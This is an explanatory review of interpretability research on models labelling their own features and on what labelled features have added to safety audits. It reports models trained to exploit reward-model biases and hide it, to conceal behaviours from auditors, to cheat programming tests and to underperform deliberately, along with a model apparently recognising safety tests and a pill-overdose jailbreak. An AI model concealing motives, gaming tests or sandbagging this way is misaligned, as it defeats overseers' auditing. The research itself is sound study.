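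- **Activation reading:** researchers insert an activation, or a unit's direction, into the model's computation and ask the model what it means.
- **Self-report:** researchers ask the model about itself in ordinary words and give it no such data.

A model that explains its own neurons by reading texts and activation values has the same information as any other explainer, so its general ability should matter more than whether the neurons are its own. The results from He and colleagues fit this, since GPT-5 wrote better labels than GPT-4o-mini for SAE features of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, and neither was explaining its own features. The study didn't test whether Gemma or Llama would explain its own features better than an equally capable outsider, but there is little reason to expect it.

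### Asking a model to define a vector

In 2024 two methods called SelfIE and Patchscopes used activation reading on models with no special training for it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested a version of SelfIE that works like this:

1. Take the unit's direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Write a prompt that ends "The meaning of the word 'X' is".
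3. The model normally starts by turning each token into a list of 4,096 numbers. Replace the list for X with the unit's direction, multiplied by some scale.
4. Let the model finish the sentence, and use its answer as the label.

A model may be able to explain one of its own internal directions if that direction is substituted for a placeholder word, X, in a prompt. This can work because every layer adds its results to the same running total, so a direction from a late layer has the same format as the list of numbers that represents a word. If the direction represents cities, the model may treat X as an unfamiliar word for a city.

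The scale matters because the early layers also add to the total at X's position. Suppose their additions have a combined length of 10 and are at right angles to the unit's direction. If the inserted vector has length s, its cosine similarity with the new total is

s / √(s² + 10²)

This is 0.10 when s is 1, 0.45 when s is 5 and 0.98 when s is 50. At the smallest scale, the later layers mostly read something else. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) suspect that a large vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it, though they haven't studied this carefully. But a vector far larger than anything the model normally processes could produce nonsense.

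Li and colleagues tried each vector at 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 times its original length and counted only the best answer. This inflates SelfIE's score, because someone with a new unit and no reference label would need another way to choose among the five answers.

### Training a model to label its own features

Models explain their own internals much better after training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the directions of SAE features, paired with their Neuronpedia labels. They then gave it 1,550 features it hadn't seen. They left the original model unchanged, so strictly speaking a modified copy was explaining it.

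GPT-4.1-mini compared each new label with the reference label from Neuronpedia and awarded up to 100 points in steps of 25. The researchers also calculated simulation scores, multiplied by 100, for the features and for two kinds of vector absent from training: the model's full activation on a token, and the difference between its activations on two texts that differ in one detail.

| Explainer | Match with reference | Simulation: features | Simulation: full activations | Simulation: differences |
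|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| SelfIE (no training) | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
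| Reference labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar direction in the training data and copies its label. The fine-tuned Llama easily outperformed this method, so it was doing more than looking up memorised labels.

A match score of 76.2 is an average that includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean that 76% of the labels were right. The judge was also fairly lenient. Under its instructions, the label "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" gets 75 points when the reference is "references to music", even though the label is too narrow.

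Surprisingly, the fine-tuned model's labels got a slightly higher simulation score (45.1) than the labels it was trained on (43.3). This can happen if the mistakes in the training labels are inconsistent, since the model then learns the general relation between directions and meanings without learning each mistake. For example, one feature fires on phrases such as "rather than". Neuronpedia labels it as a detector of technical terms about computational processes, while the fine-tuned model correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

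Li and colleagues examined 100 of the model's labels that had scored zero for matching the reference. They attributed only about 27 of these scores to errors by the model. In about 43 cases the reference label was wrong or ambiguous, in 11 the judge made a mistake, and in 18 the feature fired too rarely to describe well.

Language models wrote the reference labels from strongly activating texts, so many of the labels are probably too broad or too narrow. An explainer trained on them may make the same mistake, because training can't average out an error that most of the labels share. Neither score is well placed to reveal this, because one compares the new labels with the reference labels and the other relies on a simulator that also learned from Neuronpedia's labels. Reviewing the explanations that scored zero can't find the problem either, because it leaves out every case in which the explainer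 and the reference agree on a wrong answer.

The method's main practical advantage is that it needs few labels. With labels for only 1,024 of the roughly 131,000 features in each layer, the Llama explainer reached 71% of its final match score and the Qwen explainer reached 35% of its own. A developer could therefore pay for a small set of carefully checked labels, including near-misses and weak activations, and have the model label the remaining features.

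### How privileged is the access?

Li and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of "privileged access", meaning that a model trained to explain its own internals does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Qwen's lower scores support this. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier release, did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B on every measure, and the Instruct version had the highest match score by a small margin. Neither had access to the subject model except through the vectors that the researchers inserted.

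These related models do share an activation format with the subject model. When Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B process the same text, their activations are about 97% similar by one of the paper's measures. The figure is close to zero for Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B, so the Qwen explainer had to learn a new format as well as a new task.

The 70B model provides a more direct test. Its vectors have 8,192 numbers, so Li and colleagues needed a linear map to convert the smaller model's vectors. When this map started from random numbers, the match score was 63.9. When they first trained the map to align the two models' activations on ordinary text, the match score rose to 74.1, and the simulation score for features equalled that of Llama 3.1 8B. On full activations, the 70B model still scored much lower than the 8B model, at 33.8 against 49.7. One linear map per layer may be too simple to translate everything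 in an activation, or the smaller model may have another advantage that alignment doesn't provide.

The results for Gemma 2 9B fit even less well with the idea that a model has a special ability to explain itself. Gemma's match score on its own features was 43.5, but its Instruct version scored 57.1 on the same features. Following instructions better evidently mattered more than being the same model. Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different format, scored only 34.5.

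*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such advantages follow from a network's architecture. A model already computes in its own format, while any other model needs that format translated, so neither result requires introspection. This seems to be the best explanation of the labelling results. Developers still have a good reason to build an explainer from the subject model or a close relative.

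In one of two experiments on predicting behaviour, Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer had to predict Qwen's answer without the hint. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen was exactly right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for a fine-tuned Llama. But the copy could do well without any information about how the hint had affected Qwen, because it could answer the question itself and would tend to make the same mistakes as the original.

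In the other experiment, the researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" with activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer received the replacement activation and had to predict the effect. The Qwen copy got 64.0% exactly right and Llama got 54.1%. A Qwen copy trained without the replacement activation still got 59.9%, more than Llama got with it. Much of Qwen's lead therefore did not depend on the activation.

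### Using activations to correct the labels

SAEExplainer, the system that He and colleagues published in June 2026, also learns from Neuronpedia's labels, but it then uses the subject model's activations to improve on them. Its explainers start from the Instruct versions of the subject models. He and colleagues insert a feature's direction v after the second layer, where the placeholder token already has an activation h:

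h′ = h + (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) × v

Here ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The formula always makes the inserted part as long as the existing part, so nobody has to search for a scale.

The explainer writes several candidate labels for each new feature. Another model writes texts to fit each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. He et al. then train the explainer to prefer the highest-scoring candidate over one that sounds plausible but scored clearly lower. They do this twice, using the improved explainer to write the second set of candidates.

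The table shows averages over six layers, two in each of three models. Generative accuracy measures how reliably texts written from the label activate the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues introduced the input and output scores.

| Source of the label | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 48.6% | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, from texts | 43.0% | 68.2% | 62.2% |
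| GPT-5, from texts | 40.5% | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, from texts | 27.4% | 57.3% | 59.2% |

SAEExplainer's lead in generative accuracy is the least surprising result, since its training rewards almost the same thing. Its lead of about five points in the output score is better evidence, because training didn't reward that score directly. The explainer may have learned something from the directions that isn't apparent from the activating texts.

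Like generative scoring, the reward can't penalise a label for being too narrow. It also counts only the highest activation, so a label can score well by listing the right trigger among several wrong ones. For one Gemma feature, SAEExplainer's label names the Dart programming language, two code libraries and the terms "Zone", "async" and "Future". A text containing all of these produced an activation of 136, above the feature's recorded maximum of 81. The feature responds to something on the list, but this test doesn't show which items belong there.

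### Describing a whole activation

Instead of labelling one unit, some systems try to describe everything in a model's activation on one particular token, which may combine many units.

*Activation Oracles* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, introduced fine-tuned models that take a model's activations as part of a prompt and answer questions about them. A researcher might ask what language a text is in, or whether the model is treating a conversation as a test. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles can handle tasks quite unlike those they were trained on. In He and colleagues' comparison, however, an oracle labelled features poorly. Its labels averaged 23.4% for generative accuracy, below GPT-4o-mini's.

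It is also hard to tell where an oracle's answer comes from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. Suppose a user mentions working night shifts on a hospital ward, and a researcher asks the oracle whether the subject model has concluded that the user is a nurse. The oracle could recover the words "hospital ward" and infer this itself, even if the subject model never did.

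The wording of the question can also affect the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording could move the scores by 10% in either direction. A negative answer doesn't prove that a concept is absent, because an activation can contain a concept that the oracle can't put into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) draws this distinction and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

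Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed natural language autoencoders partly to avoid asking leading questions. Each autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the subject model. A verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

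fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

Both errors are average squared distances. If the reconstruction error is 0.3 and guessing the average gives an error of 1, the fraction of variance explained is 0.7. The systems in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This part of the training needs no reference labels, so it doesn't reproduce mistakes in Neuronpedia's labels. Some early runs without a sensible starting point ended in garbled text, so the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be processing at the end of each text.

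Explanations can allow good reconstruction without being true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 system, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to read the explanations for their themes and to give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

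The post also describes an experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B. One autoencoder was trained from Claude's normal guesses and another from guesses Claude had been told to make false. The two ended up explaining almost the same fraction of variance, 0.70 and 0.68, but only 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims were plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's. Reconstruction training had lowered the first autoencoder's share of plausible claims from 21%.

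One possible reason is that even the false guesses usually quoted the last token correctly. An autoencoder given only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes that token, still reached 0.67. Accuracy didn't decline in the same way in Anthropic's larger systems, so the problem may be less severe in better models. Still, a reconstruction score is very weak evidence of whether a particular claim is true.

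### Asking in ordinary words

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that evidence on self-report is mixed. When researchers planted hints in questions, models used the hints but acknowledged them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in Qwen3 8B before fine-tuning. It predicted that removing a hint would change its answer in 8.6% of cases, but the answer changed in about two-thirds.

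Models can sometimes predict their own behaviour better than other models can. In a 2025 study, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations, and these models outperformed others trained to predict the same behaviour. But similarity between the predicting model and the predicted one can produce such an advantage without introspection. Song and colleagues compared models' statements about grammar with the probabilities those models assigned to sentences. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage of self-report. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites another negative result, in which models could predict their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their outputs are) no better than they could predict other models'.

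*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It tested replacing a model's explanation of its answer with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. A third model, unrelated to either, predicted the first model's behaviour better from the original explanation. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the behaviour of the model that produced them, though not about its individual units.

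Researchers can test a model's reports about its internals by changing those internals in a known way. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the representation of a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Models sometimes answered correctly. Lindsey cautions that it is unclear how the results carry over to more natural conditions.

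Gurnee and colleagues investigated which representations a model can report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at layer ℓ)

J measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the model's final activations on the current token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. Combining J with the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the direction for "lightning" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a prompt about implanted thoughts led the model to later name lightning as the thought. The method also worked in most trials with other concepts.

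The researchers then split the representation of each concept into two parts, one made from at most 16 of these directions and the other containing the remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. When they asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and swapped the first part for that of another item, the new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

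This difference arises partly because Gurnee and colleagues chose directions that affect the model's words. But it suggests that most of a concept's representation isn't directly available for self-report. A model can evidently use information that isn't readily available for it to report. In another example, the model correctly continued a passage with an adjective, yet the word "adjective" appeared among the strongest directions only when the researchers had asked about the part of speech.

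In these self-report experiments, researchers never asked a model what a specific neuron does, such as neuron 4,512 in layer 20. Ordinary training gives a model no obvious way to connect those numbers with anything it computes, so a fluent answer would probably be a guess.

### Can an untrustworthy model explain itself?

A deceptive model can lie in a self-report. Activation reading offers some protection because the explainer is a separate copy of the model, rewarded in training for describing activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the explainer may therefore be honest even when the subject model would not be.

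One test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit biases in its reward model, which scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Claude had learned about the biases from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. Explanations from an autoencoder built from this model mentioned reward-model biases and sometimes named the study, although the autoencoder's own training texts never did. AI agents using the autoencoder could find the root cause of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't reliably help.

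This is encouraging, but nobody had trained Haiku to hide its motives from an autoencoder. A verbalizer starts with the subject model's dispositions as well as its knowledge, and a more capable deceptive model might pass on a tendency to conceal things. Even in this experiment, the result depended on the layer. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, so an auditor who used only those autoencoders could have missed the motive.

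An explainer can also be unreliable without being dishonest. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to report an internal signal correctly without relying on the signal. The model would then keep giving the expected answer in unusual cases where the signal had changed. Intervening on the signal during training reduced this problem.

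Anyone with access to the model can check a neuron label without trusting the explainer, by measuring the label's precision and recall on new texts. A dishonest explainer would do best with a label that fits ordinary texts and fails only on rare, dangerous ones. The test texts should therefore include examples of the behaviour that worries the auditor.

A claim about what a model was processing at one moment is harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to check explanations suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a safety test without mentioning it. Such explanations appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. They also appeared in two of 50 transcripts from real coding work, but both were about designing evaluations. When the researchers made the prompts for eleven evaluations more realistic,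 the rate fell or stayed the same in every case. One would expect these changes if the explanations reflect something real, but the changes don't confirm any single explanation.

Interventions can provide stronger evidence. In one experiment, a user asked Opus for an odd number while its instructions indicated a reward for even numbers, and Opus usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's explanation, reconstructed activations from both versions of the explanation, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, so the explanation had captured something that affected the model's choice.

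Another check is to train a second explainer from an unrelated model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, using Qwen to explain Llama's features lowered the match score by only about six points, which may be acceptable for the sake of a second explanation. If the two explainers disagree about a unit, a person can examine it. Agreement is weaker evidence when both were trained on the same labels, so the second explainer should ideally be trained on a separate set.

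## What labelled neurons and features have contributed to safety work

Researchers can use a label as a hypothesis or as evidence. Suppose a feature labelled "toxic speech" becomes more active after a developer retrains a model. Researchers can test the label by forcing the feature on and checking whether the model turns hostile. If they skip that test and report that the model has become toxic, they are using the label as evidence, and their conclusion depends on the label being accurate.

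In the published successes, labels have mostly given researchers hypotheses or explanations that they then had to confirm with other tests. Researchers could also have made some of these findings with a simpler method, such as reading the model's written reasoning or questioning it in more varied ways.

### Persona features in misaligned models

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it malicious in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause among 2.1 million SAE features:

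1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
2. They steered the original model with each of these features, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations. They kept the ten features that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
3. They steered the misaligned models the opposite way and found that this reduced the bad behaviour.
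4. They labelled the ten features from the texts that activated them most strongly, partly by hand and partly with OpenAI's o3 model.

The researchers labelled the features only after finding them and showing that they mattered, but the labels helped to explain the result. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also fires on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a character. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. This suggested that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthened the imitation.

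This idea was easier to arrive at with reasoning models, because OpenAI's o3-mini, after similar training, sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its readable chain of thought. Repairing GPT-4o didn't require labels either, since training it on about 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment score down to 0.1%. But Wang and colleagues say SAE features helped them make progress faster than simpler ways of studying activations did.

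The toxic-persona feature might also give early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already more active with 5% bad data, when the model still scored zero for misalignment.

An alarm based on this feature would need only its activation, not its label. But someone must first know which feature to watch, and Wang and colleagues identified this one using models they already knew were misaligned. They therefore repeated the first step with the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were among the 100 most active. Someone reading those 100 labels might have noticed the danger before any test revealed it. The researchers present this as a possibility, and they warn that their case was fairly easy because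 the bad behaviour was obvious and the retraining was brief.

### Harmful features with harmless labels

A search through labels could easily miss some of the features that matter most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied one OpenAI model with emergent misalignment and another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They compared good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimated how much each feature had contributed to each answer:

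attribution ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the layer's activation on a token, and ā is its average over many texts. The gradient g measures how the loss changes with a, and the loss is lower when the answer is more probable. If a feature is 2 units above its average, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.3, its attribution is 0.6. Unlike the earlier method, this one doesn't need a second model for comparison.

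Steering with one feature increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, in both cases more than any other feature the researchers tested. GPT-5 described the texts that activated this feature most strongly as long-form political argumentation, but it described what the model wrote under steering as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. An auditor searching for signs of misalignment in labels based on the activating texts would probably have missed this feature.

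OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a similar mismatch for a feature with a good effect. This feature became much less active in misaligned models, and steering with it brought their misalignment scores below 1%. GPT-5 labelled the web documents that activated it most strongly as "instructional explanatory content". The researchers called the feature an "assistant persona", partly because the documents reminded them of ChatGPT's usual tone.

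Researchers outside OpenAI have found similar features in models that anyone can download. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* asked models multiple-choice questions, such as what to do with a lost wallet containing $500, and measured how steering with each feature changed the probability of the bad answer. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with single features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned ones back to nearly normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for likely sources of these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the personas come from ordinary human writing more strongly than the labels alone do.

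### Tracing one bad answer

Labels can also help someone debug a single mistake by a model. Choi and colleagues labelled Llama's neurons partly so that people could search for and steer them in ordinary language. Transluce built these labels into a tool called Monitor, which groups the neurons most active in a conversation.

A commenter on Transluce's founding letter used Monitor after Llama answered that "berry" contains no letter "r". The commenter had spent some time trying to fix such errors with SAE features, and reported finally succeeding with Monitor. The fix resembled the one for a better-known error, in which a model wrongly compares 9.8 and 9.11. In such cases, users can choose which neurons to change by their labels, and a corrected answer supports the choice. But one person's account of one word is weak evidence, and asking Llama to spell the word first might also have worked.

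Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated this kind of debugging, using labels that cover both a neuron's inputs and its effects. For a neuron with activation a, the system calculates

influence of input token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

contribution to possible next token j = a · ∂zⱼ/∂a

where xᵢ is the list of numbers for input token i, and zⱼ is the model's score for next token j. If the activation is 4 and each unit of it adds 0.5 to the score for "Austin", the neuron contributes 2 to that score. ADAG groups neurons with similar influences and contributions into clusters, and language models then write and score the labels.

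In a test on eight clusters, the machine's labels predicted input influences about as well as an expert's (average correlation 0.77 versus 0.78). They predicted output contributions better (0.81 versus 0.65), although the machine's score was the best of 20 attempts.

The researchers then applied ADAG to a jailbreak of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the prompt, a hurried user complains of "ridiculous" advice and says they have five pills left over from breakfast and can't remember which to take next. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five at once. The researchers switched off each cluster of neurons and, separately, doubled its activations, and had a language model judge 50 answers each time. Without either intervention, 28% of answers were harmful.

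| Cluster's label | Harmful answers, switched off | Harmful answers, doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The label "pills safety redirect" fits its cluster, because switching the cluster off removed what seems to be a safeguard. Two other labels were misleading. Switching off the "medication safety deflection" cluster eliminated the harmful answers, though its label sounds like a safeguard. Switching off the "unsafe pill advice framing" cluster doubled the harmful answers, though its label sounds like a cause of harm. A developer who relied only on the labels to edit the model could therefore have made it more dangerous.

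Correlation would also have misled the developer about "medication safety deflection". Across about 150 variants of the prompt, Llama tended to give fewer harmful answers when this cluster had more influence (a correlation of −0.57), as one would expect of a safeguard. Switching off a whole cluster may disrupt other things, so the result of doing so doesn't settle what the cluster normally does. But neither the label nor the correlation could predict that result.

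Someone might have found the main triggers without looking inside Llama. The "pills safety redirect" cluster responds to the word "pills", and the "ridiculous-to-introductory" cluster responds to "ridiculous". Transluce had already measured how often each of the 150 variants worked, with success rates from 0% to 88.5%. Comparing variants with and without those words could have suggested the same triggers, but it wouldn't have shown how the model processed them.

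### Spurious cues in image networks

An image classifier can get the right answers for the wrong reasons, such as recognising a breed of dog by the background. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent built in 2024 to investigate image networks. It uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to run experiments on individual neurons. MAIA can look at the images that activate a neuron most strongly, generate or edit images, and measure how the neuron responds. To check whether a neuron detects snow rather than huskies, for example, it can test a picture of a husky on a beach.

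In a network trained on Spawrious, a collection of dog pictures designed to study misleading backgrounds, MAIA picked out neurons that predicted a single breed whatever the background. A simple classifier using only these neurons did better on the test pictures than one using all of the network's neurons.

Here MAIA's descriptions of the neurons determined which ones the classifier used, and the selection proved useful on the test pictures. But a standard statistical method might also have selected good neurons, especially if it had some pictures of each breed against several backgrounds. Comparing MAIA's selection with the full set of neurons doesn't rule this out.

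MAIA also looked for bias in a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by searching for outputs that favoured some members of a class over others. Such a search could suggest groups for a developer to test. If MAIA reported that the output for "dog" responded poorly to black dogs, for example, the developer could count the classifier's mistakes on pictures of black dogs.

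### Labelled features compared with linear probes

A developer who already knows which property to look for can train a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activations whose weights are fitted to examples with and without that property. Like an SAE feature, a probe measures a direction, but the developer chooses its meaning beforehand, so nobody needs to label it.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two methods on harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They made the task difficult by adding jailbreaks to harmful requests and by making other requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words a harmful request contained. The final test used jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from training:

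- A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of request.
- A single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training examples.
- A combination of about 20 features worked on familiar kinds of request but was distinctly worse on new ones.

Retraining the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations did worse on the new requests than one trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore probably missed some relevant information, which remained in the unlabelled error.

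The experiment tested features rather than their labels, but better labels wouldn't have made any of these features good at detecting harmful intent. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or that the SAE may have failed to find it.

SAE features helped the researchers notice problems in their data. Some formatting, such as ending with a bracket, was more common in either the harmful or the harmless training examples, so a probe could have learned the formatting instead of the intent. The researchers corrected this before comparing the methods, which may have helped the linear probes. They think they could have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

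In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison using 113 datasets. They tested whether adding SAE probes would help a researcher who tries several probing methods and keeps whichever does best on a validation set. With plenty of data, the researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance would fall slightly. SAE probes also gave no average benefit when examples were scarce, when one class was rare, or when some examples had wrong labels.

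The same study includes one of the few direct tests of what labels can add. When probes based on eight SAE features did badly on unfamiliar data, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label the features and OpenAI's o1 rank the labels by relevance. For a probe meant to detect the phrase "living room", o1 ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" last. Keeping only the top-ranked feature removed misleading ones and raised AUC slightly, by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment. On a third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, the researchers concluded that all eight features were necessary.

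Two objections concern how fair these comparisons are. The LessWrong discussion *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* includes the complaint that using one layer for every task may disadvantage probes based on a few features, since a concept may be easier to find in another layer. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, argues that recent tests mostly used clean, well-defined data and may underrate SAEs in real use. But Kantamneni and colleagues tested noisy and shifted data, and Smith and colleagues used new jailbreaks.

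Another reply in the LessWrong discussion is that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only to discover unknown features. A probe can find only what its examples define, so it cannot replace a label when nobody knows what to look for. Hidden-behaviour audits are a better test of SAEs for discovery.

### Labelled features compared with questioning the model

Three of the four teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game found the planted flaw, but they had a choice of methods, so we can't tell from this count alone how much the labels contributed. It is also hard to credit labels for the results of Anthropic's experiment on a model that recognised when it was being tested, because Amodei doesn't mention any labels in his account of it.

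In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools more systematically. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering the user, and not to confess to it. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each tool. In each audit it made ten guesses about the behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

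With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another model to write many different openings, which the target then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools, one of which made the target write the user's next message, reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of these methods involves looking inside the network.

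SAE features brought little benefit for any type of model in the benchmark. The agent did do much better with them in one case, a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. But other tools did better still on the same model:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful audits out of 16 |
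|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE features | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Choosing the start of the model's answers, with varied prompts | 15 |
| Continuing plain text, with varied openings | 15 |

The feature labels suggested a useful hypothesis, and the evidence for it came from the model's answers. In another case, the agent failed to act on a useful label. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE tool found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never identified the cheating.

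The agent's weaknesses may therefore explain some of the poor results. The tool may also have collected too little data, because it recorded features on only 50 generic prompts. If none of the prompts was about geopolitics, a feature related to the model's loyalty to Russia might never have fired. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that better versions of the tools could do better, and that most of their results come from one underlying model.

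Even so, the benchmark favoured interpretability in some ways. The researchers had planted each behaviour through narrow training, which tends to leave changes that are easier to find than those from a more diffuse process. Tools that read or changed the models' internals helped the agent on average with the easiest group of models, but made it about 3.5 to 4 percentage points worse on models with stronger training against confession.

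Questioning a model also has limits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game in which auditors couldn't identify deliberately underperforming models from their outputs alone. They also cite an agent that compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the training more accurately than prompting did. Both results are reasons to look inside models, but neither shows that labelled features are the best way to do it.

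### Shared features as evidence of honest reasoning

Labelled features might also help people judge whether a model's chain of thought reflects how it reaches an answer. If the same features are active when the model answers directly and when it answers after writing out its reasoning, the reasoning may seem trustworthy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested this assumption on five models by removing the shared features and measuring

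Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with shared features removed)

If removing the shared features lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.5, for example, Δp is 0.4. Removing the shared features usually had a much larger effect than removing random ones, so they mattered as a group. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. When overlap was above the median, Δp was above its median only 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

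A list of matching labels is therefore poor evidence that the written reasoning is faithful. The study also found that some shared features affected the answer even though the model's reasoning never mentioned the corresponding concepts.

### Whether volunteers' labels contributed

None of these cases is known to have depended on labels written by volunteers. OpenAI's labels came from its researchers and models. Transluce used its trained explainer for Monitor, and ADAG combined that explainer with Anthropic's models. Kantamneni and colleagues used Claude to label features for their pruning test.

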